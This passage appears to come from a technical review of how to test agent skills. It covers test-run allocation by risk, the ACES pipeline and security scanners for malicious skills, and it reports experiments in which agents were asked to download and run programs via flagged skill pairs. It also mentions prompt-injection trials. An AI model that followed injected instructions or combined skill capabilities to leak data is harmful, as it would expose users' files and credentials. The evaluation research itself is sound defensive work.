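- harmful advice, or advice outside the feature's scope
- privacy and security breaches
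- bias
- instability after changes
- adversarial attacks and misuse

Each category has its own tests. For privacy, testers plant fictitious names and record numbers in the data and try to get the system to reveal them. For bias, they vary a patient's age or ethnicity in an otherwise identical question and compare the answers. Zhou also recommends more testing where the consequences are greater. Guidance that affects clinical work gets extensive tests, while a feature that rephrases documentation may get fewer. A change of model provider may require all the regression and adversarial tests, but a small prompt edit may need only some of them.

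The categories help decide which test cases to write for a skill library. For example, a skill that searches patient records needs privacy tests even if it can't change anything. Zhou prescribes no metrics or thresholds, so the categories don't help decide how many runs each skill should get. Zhou illustrates the framework with an assistant for a clinical research platform. Nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations, so there is no evidence on whether it reduces defects or incidents.

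### How many runs a risk is worth

To turn a ranking into numbers of test runs, suppose that a skill has a serious defect with probability q, and that the defect would cause harm L if it reached users. L covers both severity and frequency of use, since a defect in a popular skill causes more failures before anyone fixes it. The defect shows in any one test run with probability d. If it shows, the developer recognises and fixes it.

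A defect escapes n independent runs with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, so the expected loss left after n runs is

**qL(1 − d)ⁿ.**

One more run reduces this by

**qLd(1 − d)ⁿ.**

The developer should give each run to the skill for which this second expression is largest. Each additional run on the same skill is worth less than the one before, so choosing one run at a time in this way also produces the best overall allocation.

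Suppose a payment skill has L = 100, a calendar skill has L = 10, and both have q = 0.2 and d = 0.1. The first run on the payment skill is worth 0.2 × 100 × 0.1 = 2, and the first run on the calendar skill is worth 0.2. Each run on the payment skill is worth 10% less than the one before. After 22 runs, the next would be worth 0.197, which is less than the first run on the calendar skill, so the calendar skill is tested next. From then on, runs alternate between the two skills.

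A skill with ten times the loss therefore gets 22 extra runs, however large the budget. With 40 runs to share, the payment skill gets 31 and the calendar skill nine, which leaves an expected loss of 1.54, compared with 2.67 for an even split. Splitting the runs in proportion to loss, 36 to four, leaves 1.76, because the last few runs on the payment skill find very little. The number of extra runs is ln(10) ÷ −ln(1 − d), so it depends heavily on how easily defects show. It would be three or four if d were 0.5, and 114 if d were 0.02.

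The developer can also update the estimates during testing, because each clean run makes it less likely that the skill has a defect. In this example, updating makes only a small difference, and the payment skill gets 24 runs before the calendar skill gets one. If a run reveals a defect, the developer should estimate q again for the repaired version.

A severe risk does not always justify many runs. If a defect would cause a loss of 1,000 but appears in only one run in 1,000, the first run is worth 0.2, the same as for the calendar skill. Even 1,000 runs would have a 37% chance of missing such a defect. Tasks written to provoke it, or a rule that a person must approve irreversible actions, will help more than extra runs.

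### When the estimates are wrong

The developer has to guess q, L and d. Errors in q and L have a limited effect on the number of runs, which depends on their logarithms. With d = 0.1, doubling the loss adds only six or seven runs, so the developer doesn't need to decide whether a payment error would cost $40,000 or $60,000.

If the developer confuses the two skills above and gives 31 runs to the calendar skill and nine to the payment skill, the expected loss is 7.8, which is 5.1 more than with an even split. Ranking them correctly reduces the expected loss by only 1.1 compared with an even split, so the 31-to-nine split is better only if the developer has the order right at least 82% of the time.

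A developer who is less sure of the ranking should still use it, but give it less weight. With 80% confidence in the order, the average loss is 82 for the payment skill and 28 for the calendar skill. The rule then allocates 25 runs to the payment skill and 15 to the calendar skill, leaving an expected loss of 2.33. At the same confidence, an even split would leave 2.67, and the original 31-to-9 split would leave 2.80.

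Multiplying scores from 1 to 3 can rank skills in the wrong order even when every score is correct. As Felderer and Schieferdecker point out, qualitative values can only be sorted and compared, so multiplying them, as Amland's vendor did, has no firm basis. Suppose a probability of failure below 1% scores 1, 1–10% scores 2 and anything higher scores 3. Losses below $100 score 1, losses up to $10,000 score 2 and larger ones score 3. A skill with a 2% chance of losing $150 scores 2 × 2 = 4. A skill with a 0.9% chance of losing $1 million scores 1 × 3 = 3 and ranks lower, although its risk exposure is $9,000 and the first skill's is only $3.

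Risk matrices are grids that combine a probability score with a loss score. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks. If more likely risks tend to be less severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Tools and skills may well follow that pattern, since agents often search and read files but seldom make payments or delete accounts.

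Sorting skills into a few groups by the order of magnitude of their risk keeps most of the benefit of calculating risk without requiring precise figures. Rough dollar estimates would have avoided the mistake in the example above, even if each had been wrong by a factor of ten. Some testers still conclude that they should not calculate risk at all. *Risk Analysis Heuristics (for Digital Products)* (Bach and Bolton, 2013) uses lists of guidewords without mathematics, and the consultancy DevelopSense warned in a 2007 column that quantitative measures might be neither useful nor accurate.

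Skills may also share defects. If 40 low-risk skills use the same script, a fault in the script could cause 40 times the loss of a fault in any one skill, but a ranking of individual skills would leave all 40 near the bottom. The developer should list the shared script separately, with the combined loss. One set of runs can then test the script for all 40 skills, although each skill's instructions still need some runs.

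The last problem is that a low-ranked skill may get no runs. Testers sometimes accept this, and DevelopSense treats it as a normal consequence of having more test ideas than time. But an untested skill has no record of test failures, so it will probably rank low again at the next release, even if the original estimate was wrong. Amland's vendor and Musa both avoided this by setting a minimum for every item. Bach recommends spending at least a quarter of the effort on methods that ignore the ranking, because the risk analysis "may be very wrong".

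Suppose 12 skills in the invented library have a potential loss of 100, 36 have one of 10, and the remaining 72 have one of 1. Each skill has a 20% chance of a serious defect, so the expected loss without testing is 326. For simplicity, each of the 6,000 runs tests a single skill, with that skill installed. The table compares four ways to allocate the runs. The "tiers" plan spreads a quarter of them evenly and allocates the rest by Bach's doubling rule.

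| Allocation | Runs per skill (loss 100 / 10 / 1) | Expected loss left if d = 0.1 | Expected loss left if d = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50 / 50 / 50 | 1.7 | 119 |
| Rule, assuming d = 0.1 | 83 / 61 / 39 | 0.4 | 72 |
| Rule, assuming d = 0.02 | 210 / 96 / 0 | 14.4 | 28 |
| Tiers, with a quarter spread evenly | 106 / 59 / 36 | 0.5 | 57 |

The rule gives the best result when the developer knows d, but a wrong value can lead to large losses. A developer who assumes that defects rarely show gives no runs to 72 skills. If defects show in one run in ten, the result is more than eight times worse than with an even split. The tiers plan is nearly as good as the best allocation when d = 0.1, and it leaves less than half the loss of an even split when d = 0.02. These results depend on the invented losses, but they suggest that a developer who can't estimate d should use tiers.

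The developer can also use the quarter of runs that ignores the ranking to check whether the ranking is right. To do this, the developer should choose the tasks at random from recorded user requests. The 72 low-risk skills would get 900 of these 1,500 runs. If q = 0.2 and d = 0.1, about 18 of the 900 should fail because of serious defects. If 60 fail, the developer has underestimated how often these skills go wrong. A single failure can also show that the estimated loss was too low, for instance if a skill for formatting notes deletes a file.

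## What cheap checks can and cannot replace

A live run in the invented library costs about a dollar and takes about five minutes. A program can check a skill's files in milliseconds, and a language model can grade the documentation in a single call. If those checks predicted how well a skill works, the developer could keep live runs for the doubtful skills. Kevin and colleagues at NVIDIA examined whether they do with ACES (Agentic Continuous Evaluation of Skills), a system that runs its checks on each skill in order of cost.

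### Four stages in order of cost

| Stage | Takes in | Reports | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The layout, fields and wording of the skill's files | Broken rules and a score out of 100 | Whether the instructions make sense |
| Grading by a language model | SKILL.md, some scripts and the results of the fixed rules | Marks for clarity, examples, scope and so on | Whether an agent will find and follow the instructions |
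| Security scan | All the files in the package | Leaked passwords, destructive commands, hidden instructions | New kinds of attack, and harm that arises only in use |
| Live runs | The skill, test tasks and a sandbox | Results with and without the skill, and a record of each step | Anything the tasks or the grader don't cover |

ACES applies about 50 fixed rules under four headings: correctness, discoverability, reliability and efficiency. A skill starts with 100 points under each heading, loses points for every rule it breaks, and passes if its weighted average is at least 70. The rules check, for example, that the skill's name matches its folder and that its description includes when to use it. They can't assess meaning, so "handle errors appropriately" satisfies the error-handling rule by mentioning errors, although it doesn't specify what the agent should do.

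A language model can catch that. In ACES, it scores each skill from 0 to 10 on nine criteria, such as whether a realistic request would lead an agent to the skill. A tenth criterion applies if the package includes scripts or reference files. When Kevin and colleagues tried three models on the same skills, scores from the strictest and most lenient models differed by about 1.5 points, though the models ranked the skills in much the same order.

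Of 145 skills from internal company repositories and public catalogues, 94.5% passed the fixed rules and 86.2% passed the language model's grading, even though 99% didn't declare their tools in the required field and 98% had no section on limitations. The two scores were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.14, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Some skills had all the right fields but vague instructions, and others had good instructions but lacked the fields.

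### How far to trust a security scan

ACES uses an outside security scanner, and the accuracy of such scanners varies widely. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a scanner from Cisco caught 6.5% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. Another scanner, SkillFortify, caught 55% but flagged 42% of the harmless ones. In its developers' own test, SkillFortify had caught 92.6% of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones, according to *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026). The paper warns that skills from real installations, which routinely run code and use the network, would be a harder test.

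A scanner with a 42% false-alarm rate would flag about 50 of the 120 skills in the invented library even if all of them were harmless, so someone has to check each finding before rejecting a skill. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports that 11 skills in one real library had critical findings, but eight of them fitted a known false alarm, in which a skill reads its own access key to call its own service. Adding scanners doesn't reliably show which findings are real either. Xiong and Zhang found that, of 61,990 ClawHub listings checked by three scanners, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner but only 446 by all three.

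A clean scan is weak evidence of safety. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) tested two scanners in which a quick first filter can label a skill safe before a language model checks it. More than 97% of the problem cases the scanners missed had that "safe" label.

Live runs can help separate real threats from false alarms. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a scanner that runs each skill, then checks whether a suspicious effect disappears without the skill and whether the advertised task requires that effect. On the benchmark used to test this scanner, others that used language models or agents to judge only code and descriptions flagged 43–54% of harmless skills.

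The threat also depends on the agent. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) describes SkillAudit, a system that scans a skill and writes tasks to trigger the problems it finds. Its scanner found 91% of 186 problems experts had planted in 29 skills, and 77% of its reports were correct. SkillAudit rated 17 of 226 popular public skills (7.5%) as risky. The trigger tasks confirmed 53% of the findings with GPT-5.4 in Codex but only 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, which more often refused to take the risky step.

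### What live runs add

The last stage of ACES is a paired evaluation. It grades both runs from 0 to 1 on six measures:

- whether the agent acted safely
- whether it opened the skill and followed its workflow
- how few steps it wasted
- whether its answer was accurate
- whether it achieved the user's goal
- whether it did what the skill's author had specified, such as asking before deleting anything

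The composite skill lift is the difference in score between runs with and without the skill, averaged over six measures. Across 947 scored cases from 58 skills and four harnesses, agents averaged 0.746 with the skill and 0.533 without it, a mean lift of 0.2134. The 95% confidence interval is 0.197 to 0.230, or 0.190 to 0.235 after adjusting for many cases sharing a skill.

Part of this lift comes from the choice of measures. An agent without the skill can't open it and doesn't know its workflow, so it loses marks even if its answer is perfect. On accuracy and goal achievement alone, the mean lift was 0.180.

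The skill raised the composite score in 689 cases, made no difference in 171 and lowered it in 87. In some of the 87, the agent found the skill but cut its answer short, skipped a check or made extra tool calls to no benefit. Other drops may be due to chance, since fewer than half of the skill-agent combinations had a repeat trial. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reanalysed 7,554 runs from SkillsBench, a public benchmark that also compares agents with and without skills. Scores fell in 169 of 1,421 comparisons, fewer than the about 328 expected by chance if the skills had no effect. No task got significantly worse, but with at most three runs per condition, the analysis could easily have missed real harm.

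Lift also depended on the harness. It averaged 0.36 in OpenCode, 0.29 in Claude Code, 0.13 in Codex and 0.09 in Terminus-2. These averages cover different selections of skills, so they don't rank the harnesses. Within Codex, a newer model did much better without skills, which left less for the skills to add. A document score can't reflect these differences because it is the same whichever agent uses the skill.

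ACES can test a skill alone (isolation mode) or in a workspace with other skills (group mode). In isolation mode, the result shows what the skill's content contributes. In group mode, the agent also has to pick the right skill. If lift is clearly lower in group mode, the agent may be confusing the skill with others, and the skill's author should look at its name and description. Kevin and colleagues also treat a difference near zero as a warning, though it could just mean that the other skills did no harm.

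The study also measured the effect of crowding by testing five skills in two harnesses with 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 skills visible to the agent. From 1 to 20 visible skills, mean lift stayed between 0.133 and 0.149, but average run time rose from 258 to 451 seconds. At 50, the pass rate with the skill fell to 0.55, from 0.725 with one visible skill, and average run time reached 1,290 seconds, five times as long as with one. Five skills are too few to establish a safe limit on the number of visible skills, and the study didn't test any number between 20 and 50.

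An agent may also see more skills than the tester installed. Zhang and Long report that the OpenHands harness listed 48 built-in skills in 155 of 184 prompts recorded from runs with a skill, so a test meant to isolate one skill may show the agent 49.

The ACES results have other limits. They include scores for 56 skills in Claude Code but only 34 in OpenCode. Language models graded accuracy, goal achievement and the behaviours the author specified, and nobody compared their grades with human grades or with one another's. Some runs had no score. When Kevin and colleagues reconstructed most of the data and counted unscored runs with the skill as failures, mean lift fell from 0.215 to 0.184. The average benefit is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

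Live tests can also miss a fault if the grader doesn't check where it occurs. One public skill for sanitising agent transcripts had scored 89 out of 100 on its documentation. In a single paired run, testers planted a fake access key. The skill's script left the key in an intermediate file, and the agent removed it only from the final file. Scores for accuracy and goal achievement were perfect with and without the skill, and only a check of the intermediate file revealed the leak.

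### Do document scores predict live results?

Kevin and colleagues had document scores and live results for 62 skills. Scores from the fixed rules had a rank correlation of −0.018 with lift, and the language model's grades had a rank correlation of −0.027. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.27 to 0.23, which rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

Noise in the live results could be hiding some of the relationship. *Beyond Gain* (2026) measured the benefit of 124 skills on two tasks each, and the benefits on the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.15. In the standard theory of test scores, no other measure can then correlate with the benefit on a single task at more than √0.15, or about 0.39. ACES averaged several cases per skill, so its ceiling should be higher, but even a perfect document score would not have reached a correlation of 1.

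*SkillEval* (Han, Li et al., 2026) did find a strong relationship. It used a language model's internal representations to score documents on properties such as technical detail and coverage of likely failures. Predictions based on any one of five such properties correlated with the actual change in pass rate at about 0.78. But the data included deliberately poor skills, such as good ones with the relevant property weakened. A score that separates good skills from deliberately poor ones will produce a high correlation even if it can't rank the skills within either group. All five properties gave almost the same correlation, which fits this explanation.

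ACES scored skills that people had written for real use. Their scores on the fixed rules had a standard deviation of only 4.9 points, so a document score had less to distinguish. A developer's library probably resembles this set more than it resembles a mixture of good and spoiled skills.

*SkillGenBench* (2026) gives the ACES result some independent support. It compared five automatic methods of writing skills, and the method with the lowest document score, 44.6 out of 100, produced the best results in live tests. The method with the highest, 59.1, came second on code tasks and last on document tasks. This evidence is weak because it rests on only five methods and differences of a few percentage points.

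In *SkillCT*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to predict behaviour as well as document quality. They estimate a new skill's nine-part quality profile from the profiles of similar skills already assessed, without running the new skill. They report close agreement with full assessments of 3,050 skills. However, none of the nine parts measures whether an agent completes its task, so the profile cannot replace live runs either.

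### What a scan can decide

Scans can save live runs by stopping skills that can't work or shouldn't be released. Each skill in the invented library gets 40 runs, which would be wasted if its SKILL.md didn't load or its main script were missing. A leaked password or a command that wipes a disk is reason to block a skill however well it performs. Each of these is a specific fault that someone can confirm.

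A low overall score is a much weaker reason to reject a skill, because low-scoring skills did about as well in live runs as high-scoring ones. The details behind the score can still help an author improve the skill. When Han and colleagues had a language model revise skills, the average pass rate rose from 18.6% to 38.3% when the model was not given the skills' scores, and to 48.1% when it was.

Using a high document score to exempt skills from live testing is riskier. Suppose the developer exempts the 60 skills with the highest scores, which saves 2,400 runs. In ACES, 11 of 201 skill-agent combinations had negative average lift. At that rate, six or seven of the 120 skills would do harm. If document scores are unrelated to lift, about half of those harmful skills would go untested. Even if the true correlation were 0.23, the top of the confidence interval, about a third would go untested,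 assuming that scores and lift are both normally distributed.

Under NVIDIA's own rule, Kevin and colleagues scan every changed skill and do live runs on release candidates, high-risk skills and any change a reviewer flags for one, even if the skill has good scores. They also recommend scheduled live tests after a model update and use the most crowded workspaces only for tests before a release. For the invented library, this means still ranking skills by potential loss, and using scans to remove faulty ones before any live runs.

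### Generating the test tasks

People also have to write the tasks for live testing, which takes time. The invented library needs 480 test cases. ACES can draft four for each skill: one that names the skill, one that describes the need without naming it, one that adds realistic context, and one where the agent should not use the skill. Authors can then correct the drafts.

Three other systems aim to generate tasks for any skill, and all three use paired evaluation. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Tessl. Another, SkillAudit, generates tasks to measure usefulness as well as security. *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) presents the third, SkillTester.

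| System | Tasks | Grading | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessl framework | Up to three per skill or group of skills | Points for completing the goal and for following the skill's instructions | Gains of 5.5 to 22.1 points out of 100 across 19 combinations of agent and model, on about 1,000 tasks from 500 skills |
| SkillAudit | Three per skill, aimed at what the agent can't do without it | Share of a checklist passed | 0.946 with the skill and 0.763 without, on 643 tasks, using GPT-5.4 in Codex |
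| SkillTester | Typical uses and edge cases | 0 to 100 per task | A hypothetical example only |

In the Tessl framework, one agent works out what software and access a skill needs. A second writes a realistic request, any input files and a hidden grading list. A third discards tasks that can't run or that reveal how they will be graded. A language model then grades the results.

Tasks made this way can easily overstate how much a skill helps. If the grading list comes from the skill's instructions, an agent that has read them starts with an advantage, and Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is "expected by construction". With Claude Opus 4.8, the score for following instructions rose from 59.8 to 88.0, but the score for completing the goal rose only from 93.3 to 97.5. The researchers argue that how an agent does a task now matters more than whether it can. That is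 reasonable for a skill that sets out company rules, but for a skill meant to help agents finish their work, the relevant gain is the increase of about four points in goal completion.

*Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) reused tasks from this dataset, graded on completion, along with tasks from two other benchmarks. Across all 607 tasks, skills gave every model only a small average gain. Only 103 task-skill pairs met the paper's criteria for depending on the skill.

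A grader can also require something that only the skill mentions. Zhang and Long found three such tasks in SkillsBench. In one, the agent must find the distance between an earthquake and a plate boundary, but the grader accepts only the answer from one map projection, which only the skill names. Skills raised scores by 74.6 percentage points on these three tasks, compared with 18.7 on the benchmark as a whole. The skills also give useful guidance, so not all of that gain is an artefact. Stating the grading requirements in the request would help separate the effect of this guidance from the effect of revealing the requirements.

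Choosing tasks that depend on a skill also inflates the skill's measured benefit. *SkillCoach* (2026) selected SkillsBench tasks that agents found hard without the right skill and much easier with it. The average gain from skills was 13.4 points on the full set and 50.8 on the selected test tasks. Such tasks are useful for studying how agents use skills, but they greatly overstate how much a skill helps with ordinary requests.

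SkillAudit tries to write tasks of this kind but often fails. In 384 of its 643 tasks, the agent already passed more than 80% of the checklist without the skill, and the skill added only 0.034 on average. In the 93 tasks where the agent passed less than half, the skill added 0.648. The overall gain of 0.183 therefore depends heavily on how many hard tasks the generator produced. Some of the 0.648 gain is probably luck, since SkillAudit ran each task only once per condition and an agent that does badly once will often do better on a second try.

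SkillTester can give a useless skill a score well above zero. A task scores 0 if the agent doesn't use the skill or fails with it, and 100 if the agent succeeds only with the skill. If the agent succeeds both with and without the skill, the score is between 20 and 100 depending on time and tokens, with 50 if the two runs use the same amount. For an agent that always opens the skill but succeeds half the time with or without it, the average is 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 50 = 37.5. Regressions don't show up in the score either, because a task that the agent fails only with the skill scores 0, the same as a task it fails either way.

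Generated tasks are still useful for finding faults. If an agent fails a task written from the skill's own instructions, something probably needs fixing, but success is weaker evidence of how the skill will handle other requests. Because generated tasks are cheap, it is also practical to run 20 different tasks once each instead of four tasks five times. *Beyond Gain* supports this choice in general, but in its pilot, scores on tasks from the same batch correlated at 0.55, and scores on tasks from different batches at 0.29. Twenty tasks from one batch may therefore be too similar, and several smaller batches would be better.

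The riskiest skills may be the hardest to cover with generated tasks. Shaposhnikov and colleagues left out skills that need a database, an MCP server, a conversation with the user or an outside account with existing data, and many payment skills need at least one of these. They also found that tasks were best when people reviewed them during generation. For the invented library, the developer could generate tasks for the lower-risk skills and have people write or review the tasks for the 12 skills with the largest potential losses.

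## How tools and skills fail in combination

Interaction failures appear only when two or more tools or skills are present or used together, so testing each skill alone can't reveal them. They arise in two main ways. In crowding, extra skills lead the agent to open the wrong skill, open none, or misread its context. In capability combination, every skill works as intended, but together they allow something that none allows alone. For example, an agent with one skill that reads private expense files and another that posts to a website could publish the expenses.

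Crowding depends on the whole workspace, so the number of tests needed to detect it grows roughly in proportion to the number of skills. Testing for capability combination requires a number of tests that grows with the number of pairs, because the effect depends on which skills are combined.

### Choosing from a crowded list

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured how well models choose a skill when they have nothing else to do. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received a list of 5 to 200 synthetic skills and a request that matched one of them, and had only to name it. Accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills and about 20% with 200. Li fitted the results to the curve

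**accuracy ≈ α ÷ (1 + (N/κ)^γ),**

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy halves and γ sets how steeply it falls. The fitted κ was 84 skills for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o-mini. Li describes the decline as a phase transition, but the fitted curves fall fairly steadily, to about 70% at 50 skills and 43% at 100.

Similar descriptions reduced accuracy more than the number of skills alone. The models always chose correctly among 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points when the 20 were ten pairs of similar skills, such as one that adds up a list and another that averages it.

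GPT-4o is an old model, so these sizes are a poor guide to current agents. *SkillCoach* added irrelevant skills until selection got clearly worse, which took about 26 extra skills for DeepSeek V4 Flash and about 194 for another model.

Agents find it harder to choose a skill in the middle of a job than from a list. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) tested libraries with up to 10,000 added skills and found that, as libraries grew, agents tended to open fewer skills or none, rather than wrong ones. When the same models only had to choose from the full library, they still found 73.9% of the relevant skills. A selection-only test needs just one model call and can show that two skills are easy to confuse, but an agent that passes it may still not open the right skill while working.

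An agent may also ignore a skill when there is no crowding. In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the name and description of one relevant skill. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened it in 97% of runs, but four other models did so in fewer than half. In Codex, every model opened it in at least 65% of runs. A tester therefore needs results from an uncrowded workspace before blaming crowding for an agent's failure to open a skill.

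### What extra skills do to task success

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) grouped its 87 tasks by the number of skills supplied. Skills raised the pass rate by 18.0 points on tasks with one skill, 19.0 on tasks with two or three, and 10.1 on tasks with four or more. The smaller gain on tasks with four or more could come from skills interfering with one another, but those tasks may also have been different in kind. The study didn't vary the number of skills on the same task, and it leaves when skills help or interfere with one another to future work.

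In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) varied the number of installed skills on the same tasks. They used only SkillsBench tasks on which the supplied skills had each raised the pass rate by at least four points, which left 21 tasks for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents attempted each task with only the helpful skills installed, then with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills, for a total of 2,545 runs.

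To explain the drop in the pass rate, Song and Wei sorted the runs into three groups: the agent opened only helpful skills, it opened at least one other skill, or it opened none. The overall pass rate is

**p = π₁ρ₁ + π₂ρ₂ + π₃ρ₃,**

where π is a group's share of the runs and ρ is its pass rate. A larger library can lower p by moving runs into worse groups, which Song and Wei call skill shadowing. It can also lower the pass rates within the groups, which they call context overhead.

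| Skills in the library | Drop in pass rate (points) | Due to shadowing | Due to context overhead | Runs that opened only helpful skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful skills only | – | – | – | 88.0% |
| 52 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 80.3% |
| 102 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 64.4% |
| 202 | 21 | 14 | 7 | 52.6% |

At 202 skills, the 95% confidence interval for shadowing runs from 6 to 26 points, so some shadowing almost certainly occurred. The interval for context overhead runs from −13 to 25. Song and Wei describe this effect as small, but their data can't rule out a large one.

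The two models also failed differently. With 202 skills, Haiku opened no skill in 66% of runs, compared with 19% when only the helpful skills were available. Sonnet rarely did this, but it opened at least one unhelpful skill in 14% of runs. In one task, which asked for a count of the coins in a Mario video, agents preferred a skill for extracting video frames because its description seemed closer to the request. The paper's counts of runs with wrong skills are inconsistent. One table lists 109 runs at 202 skills that began with a wrong skill, while another implies that only about 44 opened one.

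The choice of tasks may exaggerate the drop. If a skill's measured gain was partly luck and the same runs set the baseline, the pass rate would fall in new runs even without any extra skills. Zhang and Long show how selecting on noisy scores can mislead. A rule for switching off skills on some SkillsBench tasks seemed to raise the pass rate by 2–3 points, but the apparent gain was 4–7 points after they shuffled the data to remove any effect of the skills. However, a lucky baseline would add about the same amount to the drop at every library size, so it doesn't explain why the drop grows from 8 points to 21.

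*RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) reports that agents did better as their library grew, which appears to contradict this study. Most of the benefit came from the first 200 skills, which added between 3.1 and 14.2 points depending on the application. But these agents started with no skills, so a larger library could supply one that the task needed. Song and Wei's agents had the helpful skills from the start, so adding more could do little to help. A new skill can help with its own tasks while making it harder for the agent to find other skills, and a tester who tries it only on those tasks will miss the second effect.

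An agent's performance also depends on how it receives skills. In *EconSkills* (2026), a web agent completed 28.1% of 360 economic-data tasks without skills, but 11.4% when it received all 50 skills in the library. With five skills retrieved for each task, it completed 28.3%, so retrieval avoided the harm but the skills brought almost no overall benefit.

Skill authors can prevent some selection errors before any live runs. In *Skill++* (2026), 70% of selection errors involved similar, overly generic or duplicate skills. Better names and descriptions cut confusion between similar skills from 28.5% of the original errors to 1.5%.

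For the invented library, the developer could run each of the 480 test cases once with all 120 skills installed. This would use 480 of the 1,200 runs left after testing each skill alone, and would probably detect an average drop in success of five or six points. Each skill gets only four runs, so the test, like ACES's crowding test, provides little information about any one skill. But when the agent opens the wrong skill, the run records show which one it opened, so the developer knows which descriptions to fix.

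### Pairs that pass separately

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) estimated how often skills from ClawHub form risky pairs. They tried to download 5,128 skills and obtained 1,520. A program searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and using credentials. They then defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities.

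Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched a forbidden combination of capabilities on their own. The other 651 did not. They form 211,575 pairs, and the program flagged 47,075 of these (22.25%) because the two skills' capabilities together matched a forbidden combination.

Some pairs matched several combinations, so there were 78,878 flags in all. Wang and colleagues audited 200 flags, 20 for each combination, to estimate how many pointed to a real risk.

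| Forbidden combination | Severity | Flags | Valid in 20 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads files, sends data | High | 33,708 | 2 |
| Reads environment settings, sends data | High | 17,808 | 5 |
| Uses credentials, sends data | Critical | 13,568 | 5 |
| Uses credentials, reads files, sends data | Critical | 6,996 | 5 |
| Reads system information, sends data | Medium | 2,968 | 3 |
| Reads environment settings, starts programs | High | 1,176 | 9 |
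| Writes files, starts programs | High | 1,022 | 5 |
| Sends data, writes files, starts programs | Critical | 797 | 2 |
| Uses credentials, sends data, starts programs | Critical | 779 | 2 |
| Accepts network connections, starts programs | Critical | 56 | 1 |

This is stratified sampling, in which the auditor takes a separate sample from each group. A simple random sample of 200 flags would have included about 85 from the first row and probably none from the last. Taking 20 from each row gives an estimate for every combination, but the rare ones are then heavily overrepresented. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues weighted each combination's rate by its number of flags:

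**(33,708 × 2/20 + 17,808 × 5/20 + … + 56 × 1/20) ÷ 78,878 = 18.2%.**

A sample of 200 can represent 78,878 flags because its precision depends mainly on how many flags the auditor checks, not on what fraction of the total they make up. The sample is still small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 11.3% to 27.4%. The first row has 43% of the weight but only 20 audited flags. If four of those flags had been valid instead of two, the overall estimate would have been 22.5%.

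Two language models classified each flag as valid or invalid before a human auditor made the final decision. The models agreed on 159 flags, 16 valid and 143 invalid, and the auditor accepted all 159 verdicts. They disagreed on the other 41, and the auditor judged 23 of those valid. Because there was only one auditor, who saw the models' verdicts before deciding and may have deferred to them, the auditor's acceptance of all 159 is weaker evidence that the models were right than an independent review would be.

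The 18.2% is the share of flags, not pairs, that are valid, which implies about 14,356 valid flags. Every risky pair the program found has at least one valid flag, so on this estimate these pairs make up at most 14,356 ÷ 211,575 = 6.78% of all pairs. If the flags on each pair were either all valid or all invalid, the share would be 22.25% × 18.2% = 4.05%. Neither figure includes risky pairs the program failed to flag, because the audit drew only on flagged pairs.

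### Why the flags are unreliable

The program matches words and code patterns without interpreting their meaning, so a sentence such as "no API keys needed" can count as evidence that a skill uses credentials. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabel 50 of the skills and measured its agreement with the program using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.17 across the eight capabilities. It was 0.50 for sending data but only 0.03 for reading files, one of the two capabilities in the most commonly flagged combination. The model's labels may also be wrong, so the low agreement shows that the labels are noisy but not which set is better.

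Most of the flags depend on a single capability, sending data. Without the rule that detects it, the flag rate would have fallen by 92%. About 70% of the 1,520 skills could send data, so the 22.25% flag rate mainly reflects how common network access is.

A valid flag shows only that a pair could cause harm. Wang and colleagues tested flagged pairs by directly asking models to download a program and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both steps in all nine trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, and Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused in one. All three had the same skills, so the difference came from the models.

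They then gave six other models the same request and varied only the installed skills:

| Skills installed | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the flagged pair | 11 or 12 of 18, depending on the skill |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The flagged pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills at all, which suggests that the flagged pairs did not cause the behaviour. The evidence is limited, because each model had only three trials per condition and no tools to act on the text it produced. The request was also so explicit that skills had little to add.

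Prompt injection is a more realistic danger for an agent with a flagged pair. An earlier set of trials used abstract descriptions of capabilities instead of real skills, and none of the 27 runs with injected instructions led to a forbidden tool call. By the formula for clean records, the true rate could still be as high as 10.5%.

An agent with an unrestricted command line can already read files and use the network, so a pair of skills gives it new instructions but no new access. Capability labels are more informative when the agent can act only through tools with their own permissions.

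### Failures that a capability list misses

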